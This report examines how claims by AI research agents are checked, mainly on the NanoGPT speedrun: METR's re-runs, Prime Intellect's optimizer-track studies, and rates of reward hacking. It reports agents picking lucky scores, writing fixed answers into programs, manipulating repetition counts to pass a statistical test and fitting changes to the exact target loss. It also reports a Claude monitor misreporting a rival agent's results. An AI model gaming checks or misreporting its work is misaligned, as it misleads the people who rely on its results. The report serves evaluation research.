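Agents sometimes notice problems that their score does not measure. In the second Amazon system, an agent saw that about 83% of the books had no entry in the recommendation index and added a way to include them without being asked. In the recitation study, both agents flagged the same answer in the training data as probably wrong and declined to fit it, and people later confirmed the error. Both problems were in the data, however, and none of the agents challenged how its score was defined.

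The second Amazon system's headline result also shrank on retesting. Its score is the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase is among six recommended books. The agents raised it from 3.79% to 6.90%, or 1.82 times the starting value, but 6.90% was the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times. The improvement is clearly real on past data, but whether customers buy more books as a result is still unknown. Amazon has begun pilot tests to find out.

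### How common these failures are

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, how it works and which check caught it. It is much weaker evidence of how often the failure occurs, and reports that do give rates are hard to compare.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured cheating per method and found a rate of 2.4%, while Rank and colleagues measured violations per run and found a rate of 14% for Opus 4.6. If each method had an independent 2.4% chance of involving cheating, a run that tried 50 methods would have about a 70% chance of including at least one case. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the later agents cheated less. The definitions also differ, since one study counts re-running a model in the hope of a lucky score as cheating and the other does not list it as a violation.

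Small samples leave a wide range of possible rates. Codex wrote fixed answers into its program in all three runs, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as low as 37%. The judge found no violations in 84 runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but even if it missed none, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%.

Published cases are also not a random sample, because teams probably write up striking hacks more often than uneventful runs. Teams repair the scoring system during a project, so agents have different opportunities to hack it at the end than at the start. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe four kinds of hack but do not report how often any of them occurred.

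Gray Swan's reward hacking test gives all models the same tasks, which makes their hacking rates easier to compare. Faisal reports that it repeats each of its 25 scenarios five times. If that amounts to 125 runs per model, the lowest rate, 0.8%, is a single run. But the test covers only opportunities to hack that its designers thought of, and the weak-to-strong agents used hacks that none of the researchers had foreseen.

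## The NanoGPT speedrun: re-testing gains claimed by agents

A run of the NanoGPT speedrun takes less than two minutes, so people can repeat it dozens of times to find out whether a small gain is real. In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, re-tested the reported gains of six models that had tried to improve on a speedrun record. It found that two of the six had made no improvement.

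### How the contest accepts a record

Contestants write a program that trains a language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. That target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. According to an earlier history by METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes by March 2026.

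According to the copy in ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, the rules in early 2025 barred contestants from changing the training or validation text. A submission had to include enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss was no higher than 3.28. Contestants could not use extra compiler settings, because one of these saved about three seconds of measured time but added about 25 minutes of unmeasured preparation. Almost everything else was allowed, including changes to the network.

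A submission from May 2026, described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), shows how the threshold works. Three students at Yale changed the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Part of such a layer's output repeats what the network already knows about the current token. The students subtracted that part and let the network learn how much to subtract. This lowered the loss enough for them to shorten the training by 30 steps. They ran each version ten times:

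| Version | Steps | Average time | Average loss (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| Existing record, shortened | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| New attention layers, shortened | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

The second version is the fastest but misses the loss target of 3.28. The third averages 0.00135 below it over ten runs. The standard error of that average is 0.00105/√10, or 0.00033, so the average is about four standard errors below the target. If the true average were exactly 3.28, ten runs would give a result this strong only 0.14% of the time, so the submission passes. It saves 0.55 seconds, or 0.7%.

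The students' write-up gives a significance of 0.14% for the improvement in loss over the old program, but that figure matches the comparison with the loss limit instead. The two programs' losses differ by 0.00076, about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. This doesn't affect the record, because the contest rewards speed and the time saving is more than seven standard errors.

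Cutting 30 steps from the old program saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.00375. At that rate, cutting about 12 steps, or 0.8% of the training time, would raise the loss by one standard deviation of the old program's loss. A contestant who could submit a single lucky run could therefore cut the training time by as much as many real records do.

Run times also differ between machines. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but a contestant who re-ran the record program got 86.74 seconds. The contestant's new program took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, which is slower than the official record but 0.52 seconds faster than the re-run. The maintainer subtracts that 0.52 seconds from the official time, which makes the new record 85.58 seconds.

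The threshold applies to each submission separately, no matter how many ideas the contestant tried first. It also sets no minimum gain. In Parameter Golf, a similar contest run by OpenAI, a new record must beat the leader by at least 0.005 in loss, according to *record submissions*. At the exchange rate above, that margin equals about 2.7% of the training time, so a similar rule would exclude most of the speedrun's recent records.

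### METR's re-runs

Official speedrun records are a biased sample of what agents do because they leave out failed attempts. By April 2026, four records each credited an AI agent alongside a person, and METR could not tell how many failed attempts came before them. In June 2026, the company Recursive announced results from its own system in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Wang (2026) puts the system's speedrun gain at 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. To see the failures, someone has to run the agents and keep everything they produce.

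METR started each of its six models from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 GPUs at once and spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, agents spent 70–90% of the money on experiments. They could score a program as often as they liked, and were instructed to explore with a few runs and confirm promising changes with eight.

Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR divided the program in two. The agent could edit only the part that builds and trains the model. A protected part timed the run, checked that the model started untrained, and calculated the loss from the model's predictions, so an agent could not make up a low loss. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) took a similar precaution in *Progress over Points*. They replaced the loss calculation in every submitted program with their own, which also ruled out genuine improvements to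 that calculation. Their best program, one of about 900 written with OpenAI's o3, was 1.4% faster than the record at the time, with a loss of 3.280, right at the limit.

After the runs, METR repeated every solution claimed as progress, and the three best solutions for every $500 spent, more than 40 times each. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, because those models had only been picking scores that were good by chance. The other four models kept part of their gains, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

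If the noise was similar to that in the Yale runs, an average of eight runs is typically off by about 0.3% of the training time, and an average of 40 by about 0.1%. Eight runs are enough to test one idea with a 1% gain. They are much less reliable for choosing among the roughly 650 variants that GPT-5.5 produced, because keeping the best score tends to favor variants that had lucky runs. The surviving gains are well above the typical error of a 40-run average.

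The agents' scores for individual changes also overstated the total. For GPT-5.5, the main changes add up to about 1.6%, compared with the 1% that survived re-testing. For Opus 4.8, they add up to about 1.9%, compared with 1.5%. Noise probably explains part of the difference. Some changes may also overlap, so together they save less than the sum of their separate effects.

Re-running a program cannot show whether the agent discovered the idea or remembered it. In an earlier trial that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records. METR excluded those runs from its results. It also asked the models about records after number 78, and none showed any knowledge of them.

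### What the maintainer would accept

METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes were good enough to merge into the official program. The maintainer would merge seven of the ten main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These seven accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or roughly 0.9% and 0.5% of the training time.

One accepted change, from Opus 4.8, shortened the planned training from 1,450 to 1,390 steps and gave a larger share of them to the final stage, in which the model trains with the longest context. The saving was 0.6–0.8% according to the agent's scores. The model reaches the target about 60 steps earlier because it learns more from each step.

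One rejected change, from GPT-5.5, stopped updating the MLP layers, which hold a large share of the network's parameters, once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. This saved computation in the last steps, for a gain of about 0.5%. The maintainer considered freezing layers late in training reasonable but found this version brittle because it was fitted so closely to 3.28. Someone training a different model usually wants the lowest loss they can get and has no exact target at which to stop. METR counts such changes as a special case of reward hacking.

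Both changes could pass any number of re-runs, since a program fitted to the target loss of 3.28 will reach it every time. A test with a slightly different target, or on another network, would be more likely to distinguish them. METR reports no such test, so the verdicts depend on the maintainer's experience.

The maintainer commented that four of the seven changes they would merge were less general, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The exception they liked best was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, an improvement of about 0.4%. The agent had found the data-loading bottleneck by studying the step times in its own logs.

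Some of the contest's ideas carry over to other models. The optimizer Muon was invented for the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it. According to the contest's page, as preserved by ecosyste.ms, a scaled-up version of the 2024 program trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for $233 instead of $576, but some of the techniques are unlikely to work at scale.

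A much larger gain can raise the same doubt. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced a cut from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, more than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. The method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. A model with these hints can meet the contest's goal of assigning a high enough probability to the validation text. However, the time to reach a validation loss of 3.28 does not show whether the hints would help a large model trained for months.

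### A language model's estimate of human effort

METR mainly wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which the agent achieves more than people would for the same money. This required knowing what people spend on a 1% improvement, but few contestants had kept records.

METR therefore used Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. The judge read each record's code changes, discussion and timing logs, then estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would have needed. In its instructions, METR warned the judge that a finished solution makes the work look easier than it was. As a check, METR compared the judge's estimates for whole records with the sums of its estimates for their separate parts. The two correlated well, at 0.88.

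The judge's estimates of the hours spent on each record were still too low. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours in total on six records, and the judge's total was about 37% lower. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the judge estimated about seven because the code change was small. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which leave little trace in a submission. The judge's two sets of estimates agreed partly because both lacked this information.

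METR corrected the judge's figures by multiplying them by 1.58. That factor is uncertain because it is based on only six records and on contributors' memories, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. The corrected estimate is about 16 hours of work per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

At that price, the expenditure horizon is $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead, the horizons fall to $120 and $160, which reverses the models' order. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The measured speedups don't depend on the assumed cost, so they are much firmer evidence than the comparison with human costs.

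### Ten thousand runs on the optimizer track

The company Prime Intellect ran agents on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, not the network or the data. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May in which Codex, using GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, carried out about 10,000 runs. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. Whether this reduction also saves time depends on how long each step takes.

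People intervened about 100 times during the agents' work, and the agents took several of their main components from other contestants' submissions. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

Both agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any, so Prime Intellect had them remove the components one at a time and retrain without each. Claude Code also retuned some settings of its best program in this round. Together, the removals and retuning saved about 20 steps, a third of the program's final lead over the human record. Some of the components Claude Code had added were slowing the training down.

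Removing one component of a program at a time helps show which component causes a gain. Repeating the whole program cannot show this. But the check can mislead if two components do the same job. Removing either one then changes little, so both appear useless even though the program needs one of them.

A Claude monitoring agent reported on progress during the runs. At one point both research agents had valid results at about 2,950 steps, but the monitor listed Opus at 2,950 and Codex at 3,027. People who checked the data pointed the monitor to the missing Codex run, which had reached the target in 2,949 steps. The monitor explained that Codex had not yet committed this run to the shared code history. Nobody had told the monitor to leave out uncommitted runs, and its answer included some of Opus's uncommitted runs.

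In another case, Claude wrongly stated that Codex had never repeated its results with several seeds. Codex had done so, but under file names that Claude's search missed. Prime Intellect suspects that Claude overvalues its own work, though it says this part of its account is mostly an impression. This error could be an ordinary failed search. Either way, a reader of the monitor's summary would have misjudged the contest between the two agents. A program that listed every run log would have found the missing results.

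### Newer models without internet access

Prime Intellect carried out 153 runs with 18 models on the same track for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. This time the agents had no internet access and had to pass a stricter check. Some agents in the earlier runs had manipulated the number of repetitions to pass the statistical test. In the new runs, a protected script trained each proposed record on eight fixed seeds, and a second script accepted it only if the average loss was below 3.27859. A program whose true average loss was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

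The contest had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps, but the same program needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. That 40-step difference is two thirds of the lead Claude Code had in May, so step counts from the two studies are not directly comparable.

The best human claim at the time was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and that claim. Opus 5 reached 2,920 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached 2,930, each closing a little over half the gap. In the company's results table, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, GPT-5.5 closed only 8%, with 3,234 steps. The same model had reached 2,950 in May, when it could build on other people's work. It also had much less time in August, but the contrast suggests that its earlier result depended heavily on published ideas.

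Small differences in this ranking mean little. Two runs of the same model with the same software were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. For most models, the company started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so those models' final figures are their best results. *Prime Agent* (2026) similarly found that the choice of software around a model had little effect compared with the noise.

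According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad seed, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models retested borderline results on three seeds and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Opus 5 reached a new best result by retuning a setting it had set aside. An unreliable check can therefore also lead an agent to discard real improvements.

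GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable, so a run can end at a slightly different loss even with the same seed. The company deliberately did not mention this, but agents discovered it in 42 runs. The variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so agents could compare two programs on one seed and detect differences that would otherwise have taken many more runs to detect. It also means that a seed that gives one program a lower loss tends to do the same for similar programs. An agent that tries many programs on the same eight seeds may therefore choose one that partly fits those seeds, and a final test on eight new seeds would be stronger evidence.

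None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect also summarises NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology in which agents have about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs without internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. This result doesn't contradict Fable 5's 82%, because the tests measure progress over different gaps and allow different amounts of time.

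### When one test costs millions

The speedrun makes agents' claims unusually easy to check. It has one agreed score, the noise in that score is known, and 40 runs of record 78 take less than an hour of training in total on one machine with eight GPUs. Contributors told METR that they had each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records combined.

Suppose a training run costs $1 million and random variation still shifts its result by 0.8%. A conventional test would need about ten runs of each program to detect a 1% gain reliably, so testing a single claim would cost $20 million. Repeating a solution 40 times, as METR did, would cost $40 million. A developer who can afford only one run of each program would often measure a real 1% gain as a loss.

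METR points out that it may take millions of dollars of training to see how a change affects the largest models. Developers therefore test changes on smaller models first, where they can run many seeds. This helps separate real gains from random variation, but the gains may not carry over to larger models. Muon's gain carried over, but the speedups that Wen, Hall and colleagues measured for the best optimizers shrank as the models grew.

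Expensive tests also leave more of the decision to people or models that read the proposal and the records, because only a few changes can be run at full size. In the agents' logs that Shi and colleagues examined, only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real. At that rate, with each test costing millions, most of the budget would go to useless changes unless cheaper checks removed them first. METR expects some research on the largest models, such as making a finished model run faster, to remain cheap to verify, and repeated runs are still practical there.
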